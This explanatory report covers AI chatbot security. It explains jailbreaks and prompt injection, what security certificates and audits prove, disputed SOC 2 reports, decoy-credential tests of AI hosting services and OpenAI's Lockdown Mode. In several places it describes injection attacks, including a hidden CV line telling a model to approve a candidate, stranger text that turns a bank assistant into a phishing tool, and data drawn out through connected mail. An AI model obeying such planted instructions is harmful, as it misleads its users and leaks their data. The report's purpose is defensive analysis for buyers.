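# Security claims for AI chatbots, measured resistance to attack, and what a credible independent rating requires

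## Chatbot products and the ways they are attacked

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. A company builds a service around the model by adding a chat window, a set of instructions and links to the company's own records. Shops, banks and railways use chatbots to answer customers, and office workers use them to read email and search files. When a buyer asks whether a chatbot product is secure, vendors offer certificates, promises about data and descriptions of their safeguards, the measures a company adds to block attacks. The buyer may also hear from testers, who attack the product or some part of it and count how often they succeed.

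### One request, from the chat window and back

When a customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot where their order is and whether they can still change the delivery address, the chat window, or interface, sends the text from the customer's browser to a server. Many small shops use a ready-made plugin for this instead of building it themselves. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) studied 17 such plugins, found on 10,417 websites in a snapshot of the web from August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025.

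The question may first pass through a filter, software that blocks abusive or suspicious text. Some filters are simple word lists, while others are language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that model-based filters can also be attacked.

The product then assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will process. It begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator, here the shop, such as to answer politely, discuss only furniture and never promise a refund. The software then adds the conversation so far, anything it has kept in memory from earlier visits, passages from the shop's documents that seem relevant (such as the delivery policy), and the customer's question.

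Fetching passages in this way lets a general-purpose model answer questions about a particular shop, but it also lets in text that the shop did not write. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could gather material from web pages, and they did so without separating the shop's own words from other text, such as customer reviews. When Kaya and colleagues audited a random sample of e-commerce sites, about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to text written by outsiders.

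To look up an order, the model must produce a request in a set format, which the surrounding software carries out. The request may go to a tool, such as an order lookup, or to a connector, which links to an outside account such as a mailbox. The software adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the model produces an answer for the customer. NIST calls a system that works in this loop an agent, and many customer-service chatbots already meet that definition. Heaton (2026) points out in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that looking up an order, updating a profile and emailing a transcript are all actions as well as replies, and each needs its own check.

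The answer may pass through another filter before the interface displays it as formatted text, links or images. Together, these layers make up the chatbot product. The model maker, the plugin provider and the shop are often three separate companies, so it helps to know which of them is making a security claim and which layer the claim covers.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets a chatbot to produce something its maker forbids. For example, a pupil jailbreaks a children's homework helper by getting it to swear when its maker has ruled out swearing. That does little harm, but testers worry about jailbreaks that produce dangerous instructions, which put the public at risk.

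In a prompt injection, instructions inserted into a model's input override those of the operator or user. The injection is direct when the user types them. In an early and fairly harmless case, described in IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions. Direct injection usually harms the operator. Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* on the Czech news site Lupa, reports that outsiders can misuse simple customer chatbots as though they were paid AI services. With the seven WordPress plugins in the study by Kaya and colleagues, the website's owner pays the model's provider directly and so would also pay for the misuse.

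An injection is indirect when the instructions are in content that the chatbot reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker doesn't need to use the chat window. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter, who is the user, gets a worthless score and has no reason to suspect it.

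That pattern is common. A third party mounts the attack and, as NIST observes, in many cases it harms the product's own user. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report that text written by a stranger in a bank customer's transaction records could make the bank's assistant deliver a convincing phishing message. Their firm sells protection for such systems and the account is its own case study, so it may include some salesmanship, but the mechanism is the same as in the CV example.

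Other sources define these terms differently. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the attacks by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak sets an untrusted user against the model's provider, while a prompt injection also involves the application's developer, whose intentions the attacker subverts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intent the attacker defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. According to SC Media, OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and had widened the concept considerably by 2025. Readers therefore have to check whether a vendor's "prompt injection" result includes jailbreaks.

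### What an attacker gets

Attackers who jailbreak a chatbot typically want forbidden content. Others want data, such as the operator's instructions, a company's documents or a user's private messages. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*, a Finnish trade report, says that researchers at the security firm Check Point got ChatGPT to pass on information from a connected Gmail account by combining a hidden instruction with a flaw outside the model. OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerability.

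The remaining outcome is an unauthorised action, for which the chatbot's tools matter most. *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?* (Madgula, 2026) reports that attackers hijacked several high-profile Instagram accounts in early June 2026 through Meta's AI support chatbot. Heaton describes a case in which a researcher got a company's chatbot to send a phishing email from the company's own trusted address.

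Some attacks don't fit neatly into any of these. A planted instruction can misinform the user by skewing a summary, and NIST classifies both this and the hijacking of tools as integrity violations. NIST also lists attacks that only make a chatbot unusable.

### Why the model has no firm boundary

Prompt injection works because of how a model processes its prompt, which is easier to understand by comparison with an older attack, SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a surname, and carelessly written software passes the field's contents to the database as part of its own command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately, so the database never executes anything in the surname.

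A language model has no such second channel. The shop's instructions, the customer's question and a stranger's review all arrive as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model only predicts the next token, or as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label some of the text as instructions and some as data, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence.

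Training can teach a model to give the operator's text priority, which helps. Kaya and colleagues found that injected prompts got a chatbot to do unauthorised tasks, such as writing code, between 0 and 25% of the time when the plugin kept the operator's text properly apart from everyone else's, and between 25 and 100% of the time when it did not. Stricter operator instructions could also block such tasks, but they gave limited protection against attacks on the chatbot's tools. These are large improvements, but the model has learned a tendency, which some wording may still defeat.

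David C thinks it is quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. He advises designers to limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds, and to consider not using language models where the remaining risk is intolerable. NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison David C calls dangerous, but it gives similar design advice, which is to build the system on the assumption that the model can and will produce malicious output.

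Many security holes in chatbot products are ordinary software flaws unrelated to prompt injection. Such a flaw is a missing or faulty check in the code, and a programmer can close the hole by adding or correcting the check. A prompt injection can succeed even when all the code works as its author intended.

Real products tend to mix the two, as Eurostar's customer-service chatbot did. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports four weaknesses that Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found in it. He could get past its guardrails and extract information by prompt injection. He could also make the chat window run web code, and the server did not properly verify conversation and message identifiers. CX Today traced all four to familiar web weaknesses that the model had amplified. Their severity is debatable. The web code was of a type that runs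 only in the browser of the person who enters it, and Eurostar says in TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* that customer data was never at risk. The company has since dealt with the flaws.

### Forms of testing

Donald's work was a penetration test, in which skilled people attack a system to find ways round its security features. The testers typically work "under specific constraints" (NIST glossary, *penetration testing*), which include time, resources and skills (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *NIST 800-53 CA-8*). The client receives mainly a list of weaknesses. Clients usually order these tests, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Pen Test Partners found the Eurostar flaws in routine testing that nobody had commissioned, and that the firm later complained that its disclosure had been likened to blackmail.

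A red-team exercise is broader. Under NIST's definitions of *red team exercise*, the team simulates an adversary trying to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, and the exercise assesses the organisation as well as its systems. People who work on AI use the term much more loosely. Nasr and colleagues apply "red-teaming" to an online competition in which over 500 participants tried to defeat particular defences and no organisation was assessed.

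A benchmark is a published set of test cases with a scoring rule, which anyone can run on multiple models. NIST's list includes HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for prompt injections that arrive through an agent's tools. Benchmarks are attractive for comparisons because they produce a number.

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Inti De Ceukelaire, the researcher in Heaton's article, spent a few weekends on customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000. This is good evidence that the chatbots had flaws, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed, because nobody needs to count failed attempts.

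Every one of these tests has a threat model, which specifies who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can do, though testers don't always write it down. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the threat model for a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The attacker controls a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email. He sees the conversation up to that point and knows exactly which harmful action he is trying to cause, and the agent then has a single turn to respond. The organisers concede that real attackers seldom know so much. Other testers assume even more knowledge. In the most generous setting that Nasr and colleagues define, the attacker has the model's full internal parameters.

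The attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge (a person, program or model) counts as successful. It is meaningful only together with its threat model, its unit of counting and the judge used.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attack success rates across 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition tested one kind of attack, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it during a simulated task. A vendor that sells a customer-service chatbot built on one of these models may call it "secure" but be referring to something else, such as an audit of its offices and servers, a promise about customers' data, or a filter in front of the model.

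## Certificates and audit reports on a vendor's controls

Many vendors list their certificates and audit reports on a trust page on their website. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, has a certificate in AI management. According to its page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the certificate demonstrates that an organisation applies the standard's principles and controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". This claim is about how a company runs its AI work, but a hurried buyer could easily mistake it for a claim about how well the company's chatbots resist attack.

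Such pages usually list SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR. All four concern controls, which are the rules, procedures and technical measures a company uses to limit its risks. Examples are closing a departing employee's account on their last day and logging who opened which file.

### SOC 2 reports

System and Organization Controls (SOC) are services that accountants offer under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* presents them as a way to assess the risks of outsourcing. A company that hands its customers' data to a supplier can rarely inspect that supplier's controls, so an independent accountant inspects them and writes a report that all the supplier's customers can use. The accountant's opinion is called an attestation. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, an article in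 the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, distinguishes SOC 1, which concerns controls that affect customers' financial reporting, from SOC 2, which concerns the systems that process their data.

The vendor first describes its system and controls. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (roughly, whether the system processes data completely and correctly). The accountant then gathers evidence. In a Type I examination, she assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type II examination, she also tests whether they worked over a period, typically six or 12 months according to Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*.

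A SOC 2 Type II report supports quite a narrow conclusion. Pierce (2026), who performs these examinations for a living, writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that the report tells clients whether a vendor's controls "operate the way you say they operate over time". The vendor's own claims are important because the accountant applies the AICPA's criteria in light of "the organization's own stated objectives", according to TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)*. If those objectives don't mention manipulated chatbots, the accountant has no particular reason to try manipulating one.

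The criteria date from 2017, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, and the AICPA last revised the accompanying guidance in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The AICPA has now proposed updates and is taking comments until mid-January, according to *Journal of Accountancy*.

Vendors often write "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant", but both phrases are imprecise. In a Journal of Accountancy podcast, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains why a SOC 2 report is not a certification, and accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations. They give an opinion supported by findings. They write the report for specified parties who know enough about the system to understand it, so the public sees only a badge. A buyer has to ask for the report to learn which controls the accountant tested and where the tests found exceptions.

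### ISO certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems. Such a system is the set of arrangements by which an organisation identifies risks to its information, makes people responsible for them, chooses controls and reviews how well those controls work. ISO writes the standard, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. According to TechInformed, certification requires an independent audit to confirm that the organisation conforms to the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

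ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same idea to AI. It sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system in organisations that provide or use AI products (ISO/IEC, 2023). Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, calls the requirements high-level. An auditor might ask a chatbot vendor whether it has assessed the risk of prompt injection, who is responsible for that risk and when they last reviewed it. The vendor could answer all of these questions well and still sell a chatbot that readily follows instructions hidden in a stranger's product review.

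Under both standards, the auditor concludes that the management system conforms within a scope that the organisation proposes and the certificate records. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate that covers only one division or one data centre.

### The STAR registry

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, runs a public registry called STAR. Its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* sets out two levels. At Level 1, a vendor fills in a questionnaire about how it implements each control on the CSA's list, and no outsider audits the answers. Level 2 requires a third-party audit. Outside Greater China, which has its own scheme, that audit is an ISO/IEC 27001 certification or a SOC 2 examination, together with the questionnaire. SOC 2 and STAR Level 2 badges on a vendor's trust page may therefore refer to largely the same audit.

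In October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced a parallel programme, STAR for AI, which uses a list of AI-specific controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The June 2026 version of the matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Level 1 is again a self-assessment. A vendor can have its answers scored by an automated tool called Valid-AI-ted and receive a badge. Even then there is no third-party audit, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists the result as a "Level 1 certification".

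Level 2 of STAR for AI does involve one. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) says that ISO/IEC 42001 "demonstrates that the management system exists" and that its own matrix adds evidence about particular controls. The CSA has an interest in saying so, but its reading of the ISO standard matches the publishers' own summary. Its paper *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) calls the designation an initial version, for use while the industry learns more and while better ways of assessing AI emerge.

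| Document | Who issues it | What the assessor examines | Period | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type I | Independent accountant | Design of the controls | One date | The design is suitable |
| SOC 2 Type II | Independent accountant | Design and operation of the controls | Typically 6 or 12 months | The design is suitable and the controls worked |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certification body | Management of information security | Normally 3 years, with interim audits | The management system conforms |
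| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | Management of AI | Normally 3 years, with interim audits | The management system conforms |
| STAR Level 1 | CSA lists the vendor's own answers | Nothing, or an automated check of the answers | Date of submission | The vendor gives this account of its controls |
| STAR Level 2 | CSA lists the result of an outside audit | As in the underlying audit | As in the underlying audit | As in the underlying audit |

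In every row, the vendor has a large say in which systems and services fall within the scope.

### From a certificate to resistance

Vendors seldom spell out how a certificate is supposed to show that a chatbot resists attack. A buyer who takes comfort from the badge is relying on something like the following argument:

1. The controls that the vendor describes exist.
2. They worked throughout the period in question.
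3. They cover the chatbot product that the buyer will use.
4. They bear on prompt injection and jailbreaks.
5. They are sufficient to stop a capable attacker.

A properly conducted SOC 2 Type II examination is good evidence that a vendor's controls exist and that they worked. A Type I report covers only their existence and design on one day. An ISO auditor also looks for evidence that the organisation follows its own procedures, but the result is a judgement about the management system, and the buyer usually sees only the certificate. STAR Level 1 gives the buyer the vendor's own account of its controls, which has some value as evidence because it is public and fairly detailed.

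The buyer has to read the report's scope to see whether the controls cover the product. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, recommends asking whether the systems the buyer depends on are in the report or "carved out", meaning that the accountant left out a subcontractor's controls. This is harder to answer for chatbots because several companies often supply the parts. The report for the furniture shop's plugin provider may carve out the model maker, and it is unlikely to cover the instructions the shop wrote or the customer reviews its chatbot reads. The commentary also suggests asking what has changed since the testing. A vendor can replace the model under its chatbot in an afternoon, and the product may then respond quite differently to the same attack even though every control in last year's report remains in place.

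A more serious problem with the argument is that the controls may not bear on these attacks at all. Suppose a stranger plants an instruction in a product review, and the shop's chatbot follows it. The chatbot has permission to read the review and is properly logged in when it calls the order lookup, and the log records the call. Nobody steals a password or exploits an unpatched server. An auditor testing all those controls at the time would find them working.

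AI-specific controls narrow this gap. A vendor working through the CSA's matrix has to consider risks that a general security checklist may not mention, and a vendor can include a control such as "we test the chatbot for prompt injection before each release" in its SOC 2 description. The accountant would then look for evidence that the tests took place, but would probably reach the same conclusion whether 1% or 40% of the attacks had succeeded, unless the vendor had committed to a figure.

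None of these documents contains the evidence needed to claim that a vendor's security is sufficient. Security is sufficient only relative to a threat model, and the assessor measures the vendor against the vendor's own objectives or a management standard. Two vendors with identical controls could receive identical SOC 2 reports with clean opinions, even if one built on the model that best resisted attack in the competition Dziemian and colleagues ran and the other built on the worst, against which attacks succeeded 17 times as often.

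Assessors who issue these certificates and reports don't claim to measure resistance to attack, though some newer schemes include attack testing. The AICPA is piloting a separate assurance certification for AI systems and agents, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

A company's willingness to go through months of audit is some evidence that it takes security seriously, and so is more likely to have tested its chatbot. However, many companies seek SOC 2 reports because a contract with a business partner requires one, which makes the report weaker evidence. A buyer who wants to know whether a vendor has tested its chatbot can ask for the results.

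### What ordinary controls prevent

Certificates are more useful for judging how much harm a successful attack could do. David C advised limiting what a system can do once an injection has succeeded, which is largely a matter of access control. An injection that takes over a shop's chatbot exposes every customer if the chatbot can search the whole database, but only one if it can look up only the orders of the customer who is logged in. With good logs, the company can work out whose data leaked, and a rehearsed incident response helps it switch the tool off sooner.

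Many attacks don't involve the model's behaviour. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into two published versions of LiteLLM's gateway software, which developers use to connect their programs to AI models. Digital Today describes the code as malware that steals credentials and says that millions of developers use the gateway. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* traces the incident to a compromised security scanner in the company's build pipeline, the automated process that turns source code into a release. One contributing factor was that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so a compromised component could reach credentials meant for other steps. Another was that some of those credentials were static, meaning that they stayed the same from one use to the next.

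A security audit should look for weaknesses like these. SOC 2 has a criterion for overseeing suppliers, which TechInformed mentions in connection with this case. Someone measuring attack success rates would have had no reason to examine the build pipeline, and a chatbot that refused every injection in the test could still have been running on the compromised gateway. So a buyer who relied only on attack tests would be making a mistake, as would one who relied only on certificates.

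LiteLLM had twice obtained security certifications through Delve, a start-up that was by then accused of selling compliance without substance. The certifications may have been sound despite the breach, because even a careful auditor can miss a weak build pipeline. LiteLLM nevertheless left Delve shortly after the breach and said it would be recertified through another company.

### Disputed reports

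Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Its founders dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build the company, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, DeepDelver, a pseudonymous writer who claims to work for a former client, published *Delve* (2026), which alleges that the company supplied fabricated evidence, drafted the auditors' conclusions for them and relied on audit firms that signed without checking. The writer draws on a leaked spreadsheet, leaked audit reports and the experience of several clients.

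IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) identifies the allegations that matter most for SOC 2. One is that conclusions existed before the observation period ended. Another is that reports marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests. If these allegations are true, the reports fail at the first steps of the argument from certificate to resistance, where a SOC 2 report is normally strongest.

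DeepDelver also describes a trust page that was ready to publish before the writer's company had done any compliance work. The page supposedly listed a penetration test, when the company had only run a vulnerability scan, an automated search for known flaws. The writer admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. That would be an odd thing to invent, although an anonymous writer risks little by admitting it.

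In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies the accusations. The company says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final opinions, and that customers may choose an auditor from outside its network. It also says that the board minutes, policies and forms it supplies are templates for customers to review and amend, and that reports resemble one another because the frameworks are standardised. The founders later called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and material taken out of context. Digital Today reports that Delve has offered its customers free retesting and new audits. The start-up programme Y Combinator has removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

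Delve and DeepDelver both say that Delve gives customers ready-made documents and that the resulting reports look alike. Delve says customers also receive a draft report to edit before the auditors independently test the controls. That may be harmless, since a vendor normally writes the description of its own system. It would not be harmless if the draft already contained the test results, as DeepDelver alleges. The main dispute is over what the auditors did between the draft and the signature, and outsiders can't settle that from the two sides' public statements.

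The February 2026 article on "fast and easy" reports in the AICPA's magazine describes dozens of software vendors that promise SOC 2 results in weeks or even hours, some of which have networks of small accounting firms to sign the reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, says in the article that any five reports from such a source would differ only in the client's logo. The accountants in the article compete with these cheaper services, so their criticism should be read with some caution. They also acknowledge that the software saves work, for example by automatically collecting evidence that clients used to send as dozens of screenshots.

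The AICPA has since told its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, to look for this pattern. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says an examination falls short of professional standards if the accountant hasn't designed it around the client's particular risks, and lists identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests as signs of this. The standard criteria Delve cites in its defence can explain why two reports list similar controls in similar words, but they don't explain well why two different companies would have the same risks.

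According to the reviewers' guidance, one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal boilerplate, so reviewers who see warning signs may pull several, often about five, and compare them. A buyer usually has only one report from each vendor, and a boilerplate report can look respectable on its own. But a company with several suppliers can compare their reports and check whether they list the same risks for, say, a chatbot vendor and a payroll service.

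## Promises about data and safeguards, and what makes them testable

Vendors usually list their own statements alongside their certificates, without an auditor's sign-off. Some are precise, while others are little more than vague self-praise. A buyer can tell them apart by asking what observation would show each one to be false.

### Kinds of claim

A chatbot vendor may promise to encrypt the text that customers send, to delete it after 30 days or never to train models on it. Some companies that run AI models for others offer "Zero Data Retention", a setting under which they promise not to store prompts or answers. A stored copy would disprove that promise, but customers can't search the company's servers for one. A promise not to train is even harder to check, because a model can learn from a text without repeating it. Customers can only partly check a promise to encrypt. They can confirm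 that the browser encrypts a message before sending it, but the vendor normally has to decrypt the message before the model can process it.

A design claim describes how the product works, such as what a filter blocks or what a sandbox (a closed-off area for running code) isolates. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) makes one about Lockdown Mode, an optional restricted setting. When it is on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, "so no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". A single live request from the browsing feature would refute the claim.

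Even numerical claims, which look the most exact, can leave out details needed to test them. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software performed with "zero gender or racial bias". Anyone with enough photographs could compare the software's error rates between groups, but to test the claim they would first need to know which errors IntelliVision had counted and on whose faces.

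In the same announcement, OpenAI also praises its own security, saying that ChatGPT's business plans "already provide enterprise-grade data security". There is no agreed standard for "enterprise-grade", so no leak, however large, would prove the claim false. "Industry-leading" is also untestable unless the vendor names the measure and the competitors.

One setting can involve several of these easily confused claims. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the mode doesn't change whether OpenAI may use a customer's conversations to improve its models. A customer who wants to keep text out of training needs a different setting.

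### Decoy credentials and zero retention

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, found a way to test data promises from outside. From July to November 2026, he and his colleagues sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They planted unique decoys in the prompts, such as a web link or a key to a dummy Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, that no legitimate system had reason to use. Moore sent each decoy in only one request to one provider, UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports. If anyone used a decoy, he knew which request had leaked and which provider had received it.

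The prompts went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives developers access to hundreds of models with one account and passes each request to a company that hosts the model. A request may pass through several firms, and the developer may have heard of only one.

Moore found signs of break-ins at three or more hosting companies. In the worst case, intruders took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours and later made tens of thousands of requests with them. He also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and tracked which routes led to misuse. He concluded that some resellers had logged customers' prompts and passed them to people who then used the credentials in them. Ordinary logging features were enough to do this, without any security flaw.

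Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret links after more than half of the requests that Moore sent to its models between July and October, UA.News reports. Among requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, the share was about two-thirds. Overall figures make leaks sound much rarer. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, a short Czech report, gives the result as three cases of misuse, and a couple of hundred stolen keys across two million prompts is only about one for every 10,000. A buyer would therefore want the rate for the particular host and model.

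Some of these visits could have happened without anyone breaking a promise to store nothing. Software could open a link the moment a prompt arrives and keep no copy. An intruder on a server can also read prompts as they pass through, and Moore thinks this happened with some of the stolen keys, because the host had rejected the requests before they reached a model. A long delay is better evidence of storage. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone opened test links several days after Moore had sent them under a zero-retention setting. Somebody must have kept those links, though not necessarily the company that made the promise.

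ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises explanations published by three hosting firms. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored prompt samples from June and July. Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Novita admitted that a routing mistake had sent some requests to the model maker MiniMax from late May until 11 November.

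Only Together AI describes losing prompts it had stored. Phala's server could have leaked prompts without storing any, and Novita passed them to another company. Moore's summary is that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", which seems right for the Novita case. "Zero retention" does not promise a buyer that nobody else will see the prompts.

OpenRouter says nobody breached its own systems. It removed three hosting companies, which ENTER.CO identifies as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, however, reports that OpenRouter had not named them. OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is roughly one host's version of one model) until they pass a check, and it will keep using Moore's method to see where hosts forward requests. Before this, the label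 had evidently depended largely on the hosts' own assurances.

Decoys can expose a leak, but they can't rule one out. If someone uses a planted key, someone has read the prompt, but an unused key may mean either that the host deleted the prompt or that it stored the prompt and never tried the key. Moore's counts are therefore minimums. They also come from a market of intermediaries and resellers, and as Techno-Science notes, they don't show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Moore recommends going directly to a major provider when a company can't run its own model.

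His test measured confidentiality and not resistance to prompt injection, since he made no attempt to get a model to disobey its instructions.

### Lockdown Mode as a design claim

Lockdown Mode is aimed at data leaks caused by prompt injection. For such an attack to work, the attacker must get an instruction in front of the model, the model must have access to data worth stealing, and there must be a route for sending the data out. Lockdown Mode closes routes out by restricting browsing, stopping ChatGPT from downloading files, and switching off Deep Research, which compiles reports from the web, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online.

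OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic. Ordinary code enforces them, so they should hold even when an injection has completely succeeded against the model. This is an advantage over training a model to resist injections, and it follows David C's advice to limit the damage. Willison (2026), a technology blogger, thought in June that the mode looked "really good".

OpenAI did not claim that Lockdown Mode would stop injections themselves. When the company opened the mode to personal accounts in June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported that injected instructions could still appear in what ChatGPT reads and make its answers less accurate. Someone who uses the mode to summarise a stranger's CV therefore gets little protection against a skewed summary.

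Researchers at Check Point found a way around even the mode's main protection that could expose a user's conversations, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the researchers retested their technique and found it no longer worked, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*.

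How much this flaw damages OpenAI's claims depends on their exact wording. The sentence about live network requests concerned browsing, and the flaw was in another part of the product, so that sentence may have been true. But OpenAI had also said that the mode "tightly constrains how ChatGPT can interact with external systems", and that constraint failed here. On its help page, OpenAI says the mode is "designed to substantially reduce" the risk of data theft. A few successful attacks can't refute that. To test it, someone would have to run the same attacks with the mode on and off and compare how often data got out. OpenAI doesn't give either rate in the announcement or on the help page.

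Two customers who both use Lockdown Mode may also have quite different protection. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and stops connected apps from making changes where either would conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps stay available, and OpenAI advises against enabling any that the company doesn't trust. People with personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. A test of the strictest configuration would provide little evidence about the protection of a workspace with a dozen apps connected.

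OpenAI is fairly open about what remains unsolved. It calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem" and warns that Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", meaning that data could still reach someone who shouldn't have it. It expects some risk to remain from connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. In February it also began labelling some features "Elevated Risk" because the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the dangers of connecting them to a network. OpenAI will remove a label when it judges the safeguards good enough, so a missing label reflects the company's own opinion.

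These admissions stop short of David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. They still seem at odds with "enterprise-grade data security", a phrase from the same announcement as the risk labels, although the phrase is too vague to contradict them. The admissions deserve more weight than the phrase because a company has an obvious commercial reason to leave them out. It may also have a legal reason to include them, since a vendor that guarantees nothing is hard to accuse of breaking a promise.

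### The reasonable-basis rule

Under US law, a vendor must have its evidence before it advertises. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* lists, among unlawful practices, making an objective product claim without a reasonable basis of competent and reliable evidence "at the time the claim is made". Under the FTC's policy statement on substantiation, an advertiser that writes "tests prove" needs at least the level of proof it claims to have. In guidance for companies that sell facial recognition, the FTC (2024) says that testing a product after making the claim isn't enough.

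IntelliVision's case is a useful precedent for chatbots because it partly concerned resistance to attack. The company's software was used in home security systems, where a burglar might try holding up a photograph of the owner. IntelliVision claimed its anti-spoofing technology ensured that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim. The agency did not have to allege that anyone had fooled the system. It also disputed IntelliVision's claim that it had trained its software on millions of faces, alleging that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

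IntelliVision settled, and the FTC announced the final order on 14 January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). The FTC says the company may no longer advertise how well its technology detects spoofing unless it "possesses and relies on competent and reliable testing". Each violation of such an order can cost up to $51,744. No court ruled on the allegations, and the order binds only IntelliVision, but the rule behind it applies to advertisers generally. A vendor that says "hidden instructions cannot trick our assistant" makes much the same kind of claim as IntelliVision made about photographs.

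The rule gives buyers limited help. Vendors must have evidence but don't have to publish it, and the FTC's general wording doesn't specify how skilled the attackers in a test must be. A buyer can still ask what testing the vendor had done before it published the claim, and a vendor that has followed the rule should have an answer.

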